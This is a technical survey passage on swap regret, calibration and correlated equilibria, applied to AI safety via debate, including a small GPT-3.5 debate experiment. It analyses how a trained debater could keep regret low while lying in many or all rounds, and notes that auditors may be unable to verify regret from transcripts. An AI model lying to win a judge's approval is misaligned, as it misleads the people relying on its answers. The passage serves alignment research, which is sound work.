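This setting includes the weather forecaster who may announce any probability between 0 and 1. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) defines full swap regret as the gain from the best possible function that replaces one number with another. With squared-error losses, full swap regret equals the calibration score from the earlier weather example, but without rounding. The forecaster has infinitely many actions, but each outcome is just rain or no rain, so the opponent has few ways to create new patterns.

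Restricting the replacement rules also helps. If each action is a list of d numbers and only linear rules count, the best possible average regret after T rounds is of order d/√T, according to *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026). Reaching an average regret of ε therefore takes roughly d²/ε² rounds. This holds for runs that are long compared with d, and the paper suggests that the methods from 2023 might give better rates in shorter runs.

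### Forecasting the rewards first

Researchers have also tried to achieve low swap regret with calibrated forecasts. Before each round, the learner forecasts the reward of every action and plays the one with the highest forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, each action's average reward over the rounds with a given forecast is close to its forecast reward, so replacing the chosen action with another would have gained little.

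The hard part is calibrating many numbers at once. Older methods divide the possible forecasts into a grid, and the number of rounds they need grows exponentially with the number of quantities d. Fishelson and Mohri give an algorithm that needs only d^O(1/ε) rounds to forecast d separate events. The same rate holds for one event with d possible outcomes, where the best earlier rates had an exponent of order log(1/ε)/ε². The loss of accuracy cannot be eliminated here either, because *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves that very fast calibration over many outcomes would contradict the swap-regret lower bound of Daskalakis and colleagues.

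Fishelson and Mohri's algorithm replaces TreeSwap's levels with a smooth set of weights. After each round, it stores a weighted average of all past outcomes, with weights in the proportions 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the most recent. It then picks one of the stored averages at random as its next forecast, with probabilities in the same proportions.

Suppose it rains on the first and third days but not the second. The stored averages are 100% after the first day, 25% after the second and 78% after the third. On the fourth day, the algorithm announces 78% with probability 0.65, 25% with probability 0.22 and 100% with probability 0.13. The weights decline slowly enough that old outcomes still have some influence, much as TreeSwap's upper levels keep the record of a long stretch of rounds.

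The algorithm's average calibration error falls only in proportion to 1/log T, so the number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε is again exponential in 1/ε. Fishelson and Mohri prove that no other choice of weights could improve their bound by more than a constant factor.

Forecasting the reward of each text separately would take N^O(1/ε) rounds, far more than TreeSwap. The number is much smaller if each text and each round has a vector of length at most 1, and the reward depends linearly on the inner product of the text's vector and the round's vector. The learner then needs to forecast only the round's vector, and the algorithm reaches a calibration error of ε in exp(C/ε) rounds for some constant C, however many dimensions the vectors have.

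With rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the learner's swap regret is at most its calibration error. The text it plays is the best one against the forecast, so replacing it can gain no more than the forecast's error. The rate doesn't depend on the number of texts, and it has the same form as Peng and Rubinstein's lower bound. But the constants in Fishelson and Mohri's proof are large, giving about 10⁸² rounds for a swap regret of 0.15, compared with 10⁵⁰ for TreeSwap, which needs no assumption about the rewards.

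*Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) gives forecasts that keep swap regret low for every agent who acts on them. Its bound grows with the square root of the number of actions, so it again can't be used when the actions are texts.

### Fewer effective actions

The most direct way to avoid losing accuracy is to reduce the number of actions that matter. A debater facing the judge who distinguishes only 1,000 types of argument could treat each type as one action and use a fixed text for it. Ignoring constant factors, Blum and Mansour's method would reduce the debater's swap regret to 0.01 in about 70 million rounds. With an honesty margin of 0.1, lies could then make up at most 10% of its play.

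The fixed wording is important because if the debater worded the same type of argument differently from round to round, a swap function could use the wording to tell those rounds apart and give each its own replacement. The debater could then have high swap regret over texts despite low swap regret over types.

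## What is the action when a policy answers many prompts and holds a dialogue?

The action can be a single reply, a policy that fixes a reply to every prompt, or a plan for a whole dialogue. If the actions are single replies, a swap function cannot take the prompt into account, so low swap regret implies little about honesty. Using policies or plans as the actions solves this problem, but there are far more of them than replies. Low regret against some narrower sets of swap functions still limits how often a debater lies, and efficient algorithms can achieve it when there are few possible replies.

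### Two questions and two answers

Suppose a debater is asked "Is 91 divisible by 7?" (it is) in half of the rounds and "Is 97 divisible by 7?" (it isn't) in the other half. The judge gives 0.6 for a true answer and 0.4 for a false one. The debater always answers yes, so it is wrong half of the time and earns 0.5 on average.

If the actions are the two replies, there are four swap functions, and none of them raises the average. Replacing "yes" with "no" corrects the answer about 97 but makes the answer about 91 wrong, so the average stays at 0.5 and swap regret is zero. The ε/γ bound on lying does not apply because it assumes that each action is either honest or dishonest, whereas "yes" is honest for one question and dishonest for the other.

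If the actions are policies, there are four of them, and each earns its average reward over both questions.

| Policy | Answer about 91 | Answer about 97 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/yes | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| yes/no | yes | no | 0.6 |
| no/yes | no | yes | 0.4 |
| no/no | no | no | 0.5 |

A swap function now replaces whole policies, and there are 4⁴ = 256 such functions. Replacing yes/yes with yes/no gains 0.1, so the debater's swap regret is 0.1. The honesty margin is 0.2, so the ε/γ bound on lying is 0.1/0.2 = 50% of play, and this debater lies exactly that often.

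The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of prompts. With R possible replies and P prompts, there are R^P policies, and the logarithm of that number is P·ln R. For a million prompts and replies of 200 tokens, the logarithm is about 2.2 billion. TreeSwap would need about 6 × 10³¹ rounds to reach a swap regret of 0.5, compared with 6 × 10¹³ for a single prompt. It would also need, in every round, the score the judge would have given each possible reply to each prompt.

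### Rules that can see the prompt

In a contextual swap function, the replacement depends on both the prompt and the reply. The example has four question-answer pairs with two possible replacements each, so there are 16 contextual swap functions. One of them changes "yes" to "no" only when the question is about 97. Contextual swap regret is the gain from the best such function, and here it is 0.1.

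The ε/γ bound holds with contextual swap regret as ε, as long as the honesty margin applies to each false reply to each prompt. The proof replaces each false reply with an honest reply to the same prompt, and a contextual swap function can do this for all prompts at once.

Swap functions over policies can also exploit links between prompts. Suppose the judge is strict in odd rounds, with the rewards given above, and gullible in even rounds, when false answers earn 0.6 and true ones 0.4. The debater always answers no about 91, but it answers no about 97 in odd rounds and yes in even rounds. Three quarters of its answers are false, yet its contextual swap regret is zero, because changing its answer about 91 would gain 0.2 in odd rounds and lose 0.2 in even rounds. A swap function over policies can separate these rounds by the policy's answer about 97. Replacing no/no (the answers about 91 and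 97) with yes/no corrects the answer about 91 only in odd rounds, and gains 0.05 per round on average.

The simplest way to achieve low contextual swap regret is to run a separate learner for each prompt, as *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) does. Each learner gets data only from the rounds with its own prompt, so a million prompts require about a million times as many rounds as one. If no prompt repeats, each learner plays a single round and learns nothing. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), the contexts are private signals that players receive before they act, and the guarantee on how close they come to equilibrium weakens in proportion to the largest number of possible signals for any player.

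Some definitions let the replacement rule depend on more information. In *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023), a principal sets terms and recommends an action to an agent, and the replacement rules depend on the terms, the recommendation and the agent's own choice. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (2023) allows a rule to base its replacement on the reply the policy would have given to a different prompt. With C prompts and K replies, its algorithm reaches an average regret of ε in about (CK/ε)² rounds, ignoring constants. For 1,000 yes-or-no questions and ε = 0.1, that is 400 million rounds.

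A rule can cover prompts that never repeat if it uses a model to choose the replacements. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) defines contextual swap regret in this way for a forecaster who announces a number in each case. For each number announced, the comparison uses one model from a fixed class, and that model's predictions replace the number in every case where the forecaster announced it. If each model in the class predicts a single number regardless of the case, this is ordinary swap regret.

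For linear models, *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction* (2025) lowers the average regret after T rounds from about T^(−1/4) to about T^(−2/5). If we ignore factors that depend on the number of dimensions and logarithms, reaching an average regret of 0.01 then takes 100,000 rounds instead of 100 million. These results, too, cover only numerical predictions, such as a debater's stated confidence.

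*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) describes a version for actions, where the replacement depends on the learner's action and on what a fixed policy suggests for the case. If that policy were an honest reference model, low regret would mean that the debater could have gained little by switching to the reference model's answers, even selectively. That supports a claim about honesty only for prompts where those answers would have won more often than the debater's lies.

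### Plans for a dialogue

In a debate with several turns, an action can be a plan that specifies what to say at every point where the debater might have to speak. Suppose a debater chooses between two openings, the opponent raises one of two objections, and the debater gives one of two replies. A plan consists of an opening and a reply to each objection, so there are 8 plans. Adding one more exchange gives 128 plans. Adding two gives 32,768, although only 128 different debates are possible in that case.

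Treating plans as the actions also changes what stays fixed in a swap. If each message were a separate action, we would compute regret as if changing a message left the rest of the debate the same, even though the opponent might have answered an honest statement differently. When the actions are plans, we hold the opponent's plan fixed, which includes how the opponent would answer the honest statement.

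Correlated equilibrium has two main definitions for such games, which differ in when the players receive their advice. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, a mediator gives each player a complete plan before the game starts. This is the ordinary correlated equilibrium with plans as the actions, so no player can gain by applying any function from plans to plans.

In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator also draws complete plans but reveals each piece of advice only when the player must make that move. The condition then covers only trigger rules, which follow the advice until a particular piece of advice arrives at a particular point, then ignore all further advice and follow a fixed plan for the rest of the game.

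The timing matters because later advice can reveal what the opponent will do. Suppose the mediator advises a particular reply only in debates where the opponent will raise a particular objection. A debater that receives its whole plan at the start can predict the objection and choose another opening. If the advice arrives move by move, the debater gets this information only after it has chosen its opening. Every normal-form correlated equilibrium is therefore also an extensive-form one, but the reverse is not true.

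Researchers introduced the extensive-form version partly because they expected the normal-form version to be too hard to compute. Dagan et al. and Peng and Rubinstein later showed that polynomial time is enough for any constant ε.

Daskalakis and colleagues list the best known number of rounds for several sets of replacement rules. The game tree has m nodes. Linear rules, explained below, include all trigger rules. The last column is calculated with m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

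| Replacement rules | Equilibrium | Rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan throughout | Coarse correlated | m/ε² | 10⁵ |
| Trigger rules | Extensive-form correlated | m²/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Linear rules | Linear correlated | m²/ε² | 10⁸ |
| All functions from plans to plans | Normal-form correlated | m^O(1/ε) | 10³⁰ |

They prove the exponential lower bound for the last row using a very short game. The learner picks an opening, the opponent raises one of n objections, and the learner gives one of two answers. A plan specifies an answer to every possible objection, so the learner has at least 2ⁿ plans.

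The opponent in the proof draws plans at random and rewards the learner for matching them. Two random plans give the same answer to about half of the objections, so the rewards for agreement and disagreement nearly cancel. The learner therefore earns much only if its plan closely resembles the one the opponent chose. This makes each random plan work almost like a separate action, and the opponent can use the binary-tree strategy that forces high swap regret in one-step games. So it can be hard to keep swap regret low in a debate even if every message is a choice between a few options.

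These lower bounds concern learning, so another method might still compute an equilibrium quickly. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is unlikely for a broader class of games, in which each player picks a point from a region with flat sides. At very high precision, finding a correlated equilibrium that mixes only polynomially many outcomes is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. At moderate precision, the proof depends on a conjecture. OpenAI says it has proved the conjecture, but Anagnostides and colleagues do not rely on that claim because human experts have not yet verified it. The question is still open for extensive-form games.

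### Stopping at the first lie

A trigger rule protects only weakly against lies because it changes the debater's behaviour at one point in the dialogue. If the debater has 100 opportunities to tell its first lie, it can spread its lies across them, and the bound on the total is 100 times weaker than the bound for each opportunity. Internal regret has the same weakness when there are many actions.

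Linear rules can correct all the lies together. Suppose a model answers yes to each of the two divisibility questions half of the time. It could be mixing the policies yes/yes and no/no equally, or yes/no and no/yes. Replacing no/yes with yes/no would gain nothing in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A language model assigns probabilities to replies, not to whole policies, so its swap regret over policies is undefined until someone chooses a mixture. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, explain that this ambiguity has led to several competing definitions of swap regret.

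A linear rule avoids the problem by working directly on the probabilities. Each new probability is a weighted sum of the old ones, possibly plus a constant. Every contextual swap function is linear, so low linear swap regret is enough for the ε/γ bound on false replies. In the example with two judges, the rule "say yes about 91 as often as you would have said no about 97" is also linear, and it gains the full 0.05.

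For a dialogue, take the rule that follows the debater's plan until it is about to tell its first lie, and then switches to a fixed honest plan for the rest of the debate. This rule is linear because it takes the probability of each first lie and moves it to the honest continuation from that point. Let q be the share of debates in which the debater lies at least once. If the switch would have earned at least γ more, on average over those debates, then the rule gains at least γ·q, so a linear swap regret of at most ε implies

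q ≤ ε/γ

This calculation follows from the definitions and is not a published theorem about debate. It limits the share of debates that contain any lie, which is stronger than limiting the share of false statements. But the margin could easily be negative if the rules assign a debater to defend a false claim, since admitting the truth would then usually lose the debate.

### Profile swap regret and response-based approachability

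Arunachaleswaran and colleagues propose profile swap regret for two-player games, including games with many prompts or turns. It starts from the average record of play, which shows how often each part of the learner's strategy coincided with each part of the opponent's. The calculation has three steps:

1. Split the record into pieces with weights λₖ. In each piece, the learner plays one mixed strategy xₖ and the opponent independently plays one mixed strategy yₖ.
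2. For each piece, calculate how much more the learner would have earned with a best response to yₖ.
3. Average these gains using the weights, and choose the split that gives the lowest average.

Profile swap regret = min Σₖ λₖ·[ maxₓ u(x, yₖ) − u(xₖ, yₖ) ]

Profile swap regret is zero if the record could have come from a series of periods in each of which the learner gave a best response. In the example with two judges, the only possible split separates the rounds with the strict judge from those with the gullible one, so profile swap regret is 0.05.

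Profile swap regret is never lower than linear swap regret, so it supports the same honesty bounds. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that it also exactly determines whether a planning opponent can exploit the learner. But it can be zero while swap regret over complete policies or plans remains high, so even if both players have low profile swap regret, their joint play may be an outcome that no mediator could produce by advising them both. With only one prompt and one turn, all these notions equal ordinary swap regret.

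Their algorithm brings the average record within a distance of order 1/√T of one with no profile swap regret, and its running time per round is polynomial in the size of the game and the number of rounds. Calculating that distance for a given record is NP-hard, even in games where the players only map prompts to replies. An auditor may therefore be unable to check a debater's profile swap regret from its transcripts, even if the training algorithm guarantees that it is low. The algorithm also needs a description of the game and the opponent's full strategy in every round. A learner given only the rewards its own strategies would have earned has to control a stricter notion, polytope swap regret, to get the same protection against exploitation.

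*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* controls linear and profile swap regret with one simpler algorithm. The algorithm keeps the actual record of play alongside an ideal record, in which the learner always gives a best response to an imagined opponent. In each round it does the following:

1. It takes the accumulated difference between the two records and uses it to set up a zero-sum game between the learner and an imagined opponent.
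2. It solves this game and plays the learner's part of the solution.
3. It adds the imagined opponent's part, paired with a best response to it, to the ideal record.
4. It observes the real rewards and updates the actual record.

The solution of the zero-sum game ensures that each round's difference has no positive component along the accumulated difference. By Pythagoras, the accumulated difference therefore grows in length no faster than √T, and the average difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The ideal record has neither linear nor profile swap regret, so both kinds of regret shrink in the actual record.

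If d numbers describe the learner's strategy, the new algorithm needs the roughly d²/ε² rounds given earlier for linear rules, while the best previous efficient algorithm for general strategy sets needed about d⁸/ε². The new algorithm has to solve a zero-sum game in every round. Before the first round, it also has to rescale the strategy set using the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a symmetric version of the set. This rescaling is efficient if the set's boundaries are listed explicitly, but can be infeasible otherwise.

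Because d counts every combination of prompt and reply, it is 2,000 for a debater that answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Ignoring constants, reaching a linear swap regret of 0.1 then takes about 400 million rounds, compared with more than 10²⁸ for the earlier algorithm. For free-text replies of 200 tokens, however, d is at least 10⁹⁴⁰. The algorithm avoids exponential growth as prompts are added, but it still has to list every possible reply.

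## Could a text-generating policy run such an algorithm?

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can sample from a distribution over 10⁹⁴⁰ possible replies without listing them. In principle, it could run a no-swap-regret algorithm if training could reliably find texts that would have done well against the opponent's past arguments. Current training methods don't guarantee this, and the model usually learns only from texts it has produced.

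### What the theory needs and what training provides

TreeSwap, the algorithm by Dagan and colleagues, needs three things that ordinary training provides only in part.

| TreeSwap needs | Language-model training provides |
|---|---|
| A distribution over texts that the learner can store and sample from | This, for any distribution the network can represent |
| The reward of every possible text in every round | The rewards of the texts the model produced |
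| A learner with low external regret at every level, whatever the opponent does | Gradient updates without such a guarantee |

Chen and colleagues say that a distribution has an efficient representation if a procedure can sample from it in time that grows only with log N. Their examples are a single text, the uniform distribution over all texts, a short list of texts with their probabilities, and mixtures of a few of these. A language model can represent many more distributions and can also calculate the probability of any given text.

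The rewards are harder to obtain. If the judge is a model, it could score texts that the debater didn't produce, but it would have to run once for each text. In a debate with several turns, the opponent would also have to answer each new text before the judge could score the result.

Training can come close to a good external-regret learner in one respect. Reinforcement learning for language models often penalizes moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the ideal result gives each text a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(η·G). Here G is the text's total reward, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. This is exponential weights with the starting model's probabilities as the initial weights instead of equal ones. Gradient training only approximates this ideal,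 and there is no general guarantee of how closely.

A good starting model can save many rounds. The term ln N in the earlier analysis of exponential weights came from starting with equal weights. If the best text instead starts with probability p, the term becomes ln(1/p). For a 200-token text whose tokens have an average probability of 37% under the starting model, ln(1/p) is about 200, compared with 2,164 for equal weights. The learner then needs about one-eleventh as many rounds to do nearly as well as that text. But the saving disappears if the starting model would almost never write the best honest argument.

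### Several policies on different schedules

A developer could apply TreeSwap to language models by training d copies of the same model on different schedules, then picking one copy at random to write the argument in each debate. Dagan and colleagues don't describe such a scheme, so this is only an interpretation of their algorithm.

With d = 3 copies and M = 100 updates per learner, a full run would last a million debates.

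| Copy | Updates after every | Returns to the starting model after every |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10,000 debates | 1,000,000 debates (the end of the run) |
| Medium | 100 debates | 10,000 debates |
| Fast | 1 debate | 100 debates |

Each copy would stay fixed between updates and then train on the average rewards since its last update. The average would have to cover all the debates in that period, including those where another copy wrote the argument.

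Ordinary training has only one policy and doesn't regularly return it to the starting model. The restarts matter because old experience can make a learner slow to adapt, as it did for the critic in the earlier example, whose opponent switched to flawed arguments. A fast copy that had just restarted would have no old experience to overcome, so it could learn within its 100 debates to search for flaws.

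TreeSwap's proof holds for any external-regret learner, so the copies don't have to use exponential weights. If each copy had external regret of at most 0.05 over its 100 updates, the mixture would have swap regret of at most 0.05 + 1/3, or about 0.38. But for 200-token texts with equal starting weights, the bound for exponential weights after 100 updates is √(2,164/200), or about 3.3, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. The scheme would work only if language models learned much faster than the worst-case bound guarantees.

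### Why a perfect best response is not enough

A learner could avoid calculating the reward of every text by using another procedure, which Chen and colleagues call an optimization oracle, to find the best one. A pure oracle takes the opponent's past strategies and returns the single action that would have earned the most in total against them. A capable language model might serve as this oracle if it could read the opponent's past arguments and write the best reply to them.

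A learner that follows a pure oracle's advice is easy to exploit. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and A earns 0.5 in the first round while B earns nothing. From then on, the opponent gives a reward of 1 to the action with the lower total and 0 to the other. The oracle always recommends the action with the higher total, so the learner earns nothing after the first round. Playing either action every round would have earned about 0.5 per round on average.

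More elaborate ways of using a pure oracle don't solve the problem when N is large. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) study learners that can request either the reward of any one action against any one move by the opponent, or the best action against any mixture of the opponent's moves. Each request takes one unit of time. They prove that no algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee an average external regret below 0.5 in less than about √N units of time. Their own algorithm reaches a regret of ε in about √N/ε² units, apart from logarithmic factors. Without requests for the best action, the time would be proportional to N.

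For 200-token texts, √N is about 10⁴⁷⁰. The lower bound holds even when the learner can look up individual rewards, so a judge that can score any text does not avoid it. Hazan and Koren prove a similar result for zero-sum games, where finding a strategy whose payoff is reliably within 0.25 of the equilibrium value takes about √N time even if both players have pure oracles.

Chen and colleagues' result is a limit on computing time, though they describe it as a lower bound on regret. Exponential weights achieves low external regret without an oracle, but it takes far too long to run when the actions are texts.

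The result also shows how much harder it is to learn against an opponent than from a fixed source of data. If every example comes from the same distribution, a learner with an optimization oracle needs a number of examples that grows only with log N. It can pick whatever did best on those examples, because the next ones will be similar. But an opponent can change its behaviour as soon as the learner settles on an action.

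### Adding noise to the best response

A smooth oracle adds a random number to each action's total reward and returns the action with the highest sum. In the two-action example, enough noise makes the learner choose A and B about equally often, so it earns about 0.5 per round and has little regret.

One type of noise turns this procedure into exponential weights. Suppose the oracle multiplies each action's total reward by η and adds an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, which is a standard model of the largest of many random values. The probability that action i comes out highest is then

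exp(η·Gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(η·Gⱼ)

where Gᵢ is the total reward of action i. With η = 0.5 and two actions whose totals are 52 and 50, the oracle returns the better one 73% of the time. One call to the oracle thus gives one sample from exponential weights, and the learner never has to calculate N weights. Language models use the same formula to choose each token, with scores from the network in place of total rewards.

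With a smooth oracle, the Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader method keeps average external regret at order √(ln N / T) using one oracle call per round, so it would be practical for texts if such an oracle were available.

But a smooth oracle is much more powerful than a pure one. It must act as if it had drawn a separate random number for each of the 10⁹⁴⁰ texts. If a learner could quickly imitate a smooth oracle using a pure oracle and individual rewards, the learner could also reach low external regret quickly, which Hazan and Koren proved impossible in general. A smooth oracle is feasible in some structured problems. If each action is a short list of numbers and the reward is a linear function of them, the oracle only needs noise for each number in the list.

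### The algorithm by Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues use a smooth oracle to keep external and internal regret low at the same time. Their algorithm learns which replacement rules would have worked well. There are N² rules of the form "play j instead of i", counting those that change nothing, and N rules of the form "always play j". Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm calls the oracle S times. In each call, the oracle adds fresh noise to the total reward that every rule would have earned and returns the rule with the highest sum.
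2. The algorithm combines the S returned rules into one mixture, in which each rule's weight is the share of calls that returned it.
3. It finds a distribution over actions that this mixture leaves unchanged, which is called a fixed point.
4. It plays that distribution, observes the rewards and updates the rules' totals.

The fixed point serves the same purpose as the stationary distribution in Blum and Mansour's method, so the learner earns exactly what the mixture of rules would have earned.

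Finding a fixed point over all N actions would take far too long, so the algorithm uses only a sample of S rules. These rules involve at most 2S actions and move probability only among them, so some fixed point gives every other action zero probability. The algorithm can find such a point by solving a linear program with about 2S variables.

Suppose S is 4, and the oracle returns "play B instead of A" twice, "play C instead of B" once and "play A instead of C" once. If A, B and C have probabilities a, b and c, the mixture moves a/2 from A to B, b/4 from B to C and c/4 from C to A. The distribution stays the same if these amounts are equal, which happens when a is 0.2 and both b and c are 0.4. The learner needs to consider only these three texts, however many others there are.

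The sample has to be large enough to represent the full distribution over rules. Chen and colleagues use a sample size of S = T·log(T/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, total external and internal regret are then both at most of order √(T ln N), or √(ln N / T) per round. The other work in each round takes time polynomial in T.

For 200-token texts, an average regret of 0.1 takes about 216,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. With δ = 0.01, the algorithm makes about 3.7 million oracle calls per round, or 8 × 10¹¹ in total. If each call means finding the best of about 10¹⁸⁸⁰ noisy rules, the algorithm is not a practical way to train current models. In *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk about the work, Hazan (2023) said that the algorithm was "not yet practical", but hoped that its use of randomness would suggest improvements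 to debate, such as adding noise to the judge's probabilities or to the debater's choice of words.

### Low internal regret says little about texts

Even if the algorithm were practical, its guarantee would not limit lying. Choosing 200-token texts uniformly at random already gives internal regret of at most 10⁻⁹⁴⁰. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that internal regret means little by itself in large games, which is why their algorithm also controls external regret.

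A debater can keep both its internal and external regret low and still lie in every round. In the earlier version of the four-argument game with 1,000 topics, the debater that cycles through the lies has almost no internal regret. Its external regret is far below zero, because repeating any single argument would put it on the wrong topic almost every time. Its swap regret, however, is 0.1.

Swap regret is at most the internal regret times the number of different texts to which the debater has ever given positive probability. This is because each text's best replacement gains at most the internal regret, and replacing a text that never had positive probability gains nothing. The bound doesn't help with the algorithm by Chen and colleagues, which can give positive probability to millions of new texts in each round.

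A smooth oracle would be more useful inside TreeSwap. Each of TreeSwap's levels can use exponential weights, and one oracle call with Gumbel noise gives a sample from them. The learner could pick a level at random and call the oracle once, using the opponent's arguments from the period on which that level has trained. This would give TreeSwap's full swap-regret guarantee without listing every text. The combination follows from the two results but is not a theorem in either paper. It saves computation in each round but does not reduce the number of rounds, which remains impossibly large at useful levels of swap regret.

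### When only a few texts earn a reward

Chen and colleagues show that their algorithm also achieves low swap regret in games where r of the N texts earn 1 whatever the opponent does, and every other text earns either 0 or a small amount s. They suggest that debate is somewhat similar because only a few relevant sentences can earn a reward on any question.

Low external regret makes the learner spend most of its time on the r rewarding texts, since one of them would have earned 1 in every round. Low internal regret then limits what it could gain by replacing any one of these texts with another. Chen and colleagues conclude that average swap regret is at most 2s plus a term of order r·√(ln N / T), so r replaces N in the penalty for converting internal regret to swap regret.

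However, the assumption is so strong that internal regret isn't needed. If no reward exceeds 1, no swap function can average more than 1 per round, and a fixed rewarding text already averages 1. Swap regret therefore equals external regret in this game, and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader would be enough.

In a real debate, the best argument usually depends on what the opponent says. Suppose there are still only r texts that can win, but each wins only against certain arguments. If the learner uses other texts in a share q of its play, then

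Swap regret ≤ q + r · (internal regret)

With 1,000 such texts, keeping the second term below 0.01 requires internal regret below 0.00001. Reaching that with 200-token texts takes about 2 × 10¹³ rounds, again ignoring constants. Low external regret also no longer ensures that q is small. If each text wins on only one of 1,000 equally common topics, a single fixed text averages 0.001, so a debater that always writes nonsense has external regret of only 0.001.

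### An early experiment with noisy debaters

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps in actual debates. They ran the experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, using GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones, for both debaters and the judge. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of more than 6,500 multiple-choice questions about nearly 400 long passages. GPT-3.5 did poorly on the harder questions, so they used a random sample of 100 easier ones.

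In each debate, one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong answer. Both could read the passage and quote from it, while the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. After each round, the judge gave the probability that each answer was correct, and these probabilities were the debaters' rewards. The judge could then vote or continue to another round, up to five in total.

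The researchers compared four versions. In the first, the control, the debaters and judge always chose the most likely next token. The second added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the probabilities that each debater saw. In the third, the debaters sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.8, which makes less likely tokens more common. The fourth combined the noise and the sampling.

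The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three noisy versions than in the control. The combined version did best, with a p-value of 0.045 in a one-tailed test. In that version, the judge also less often failed to give an answer, with a p-value of 0.035. In the control, the judge's probabilities often stayed close to 50%.

This is weak evidence that noise helps. The researchers compared three noisy versions with the same control, and a simple correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017. The noise also differed from that in the theory. A smooth oracle adds a separate random number to the total reward of every possible text, whereas the experiment changed a single reported probability or made the choice of each token more random.

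The experiment did not measure swap regret or test the new algorithm. The debaters didn't learn from one debate to the next, because the researchers didn't train the models and changed only the prompts and the sampling. Measuring swap regret also requires replacing a debater's arguments by a fixed rule and asking the judge to score the changed debates, which the researchers didn't do. The results show how often the judge was right, but not whether a debater could have won more often with different arguments.

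The debaters also couldn't choose to be honest about the answer, because the researchers assigned each one an answer and told it never to concede. Only one side could win, so the game was close to zero-sum. Chen and colleagues note that low external regret is enough to reach equilibrium in such games.

### Learning only from the text produced

Without an oracle, a learner can learn only from the rewards of the texts it produces. As noted earlier, this multiplies the number of rounds TreeSwap needs by about N.

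BanditTreeSwap, the version of TreeSwap for this setting, estimates each text's loss, which is 1 minus its reward. When it produces a text, it divides that text's loss by the text's probability and counts the loss of every other text as zero. If a text has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a reward of 0, the estimate is 1,000 in the rounds where the text appears and 0 in the others. The average over many rounds is correct, but any single estimate is far off. BanditTreeSwap adds a small constant to the probability before dividing, which limits the largest estimates but introduces a slight bias.

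Each level learns only from the texts it chose. So in the scheme with three copies of a language model, each copy would train only on the debates in which it wrote the argument, about a third of the total.

For a text with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, the estimate would be up to 10²⁰⁰ if the text appeared and zero otherwise, so it would be useless for training. Scoring a few dozen texts per prompt instead of one would make little difference.

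Language models can still learn from relatively few samples because an update that makes one text more likely also makes similar texts more likely. This helps if similar texts tend to earn similar rewards, but a bound that allows the N rewards to be unrelated does not reflect that benefit. Avoiding the factor of N requires assuming some connection between the rewards.

### Rewards that add up

*Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* makes one such assumption, that each action is a selection of at most m elements from a set of d and its reward is the sum of the selected elements' rewards. The learner sees only the sum. There can be about dᵐ actions, but each round has only d unknown element rewards.

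The learner can estimate all d numbers even though it never sees them separately. Suppose it chooses two of the three elements a, b and c, with each pair equally likely. It multiplies the total reward by 1.5 to estimate the reward of each chosen element, and by −1.5 to estimate the reward of the one it left out. The table shows the estimates if the true rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Pair chosen | Total reward | Estimate for a | Estimate for b | Estimate for c |
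|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| a and c | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| b and c | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The estimates are individually inaccurate but exactly right on average. In general, the multipliers depend on how often the learner chooses each pair of elements together.

The algorithm uses several levels on different schedules, as TreeSwap does. It draws one action from the mixture of all levels, estimates the reward of every element, and sends the same estimates to every level, so all levels can learn from every round, unlike in BanditTreeSwap. To limit the error in these estimates, each level spends a small share of its play on about d actions that together cover all the elements well.

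The algorithm also stores one number per element rather than a probability for each action, and converts these numbers into a distribution over a small set of actions. The paper shows that each round takes time polynomial in d and m for several common problems, including choosing a fixed number of items, finding routes through a network and putting items in order.

After T rounds, the average swap regret is at most

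45 · log(d·log T) / log T

The bound depends on d only through a logarithm, but it falls very slowly as T grows. With just ten elements, it stays above 1 until T exceeds 10¹⁶⁰. It also assumes that the opponent chooses all rewards in advance, which a debater who responds to earlier arguments does not do. It limits the expected gain from a rule chosen before the random draws, which avoids the problem of counting only sampled actions. The paper leaves open whether a similar bound holds for the regret on the actions actually drawn.

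The assumption that rewards add up does not fit free text. We could treat each possible token in each position as an element, which gives 10 million elements for a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000. But the rewards would add up only if each token's contribution did not depend on the other tokens. Adding "not" to a sentence can turn a truth into a lie, so the word's contribution depends on the rest of the sentence.

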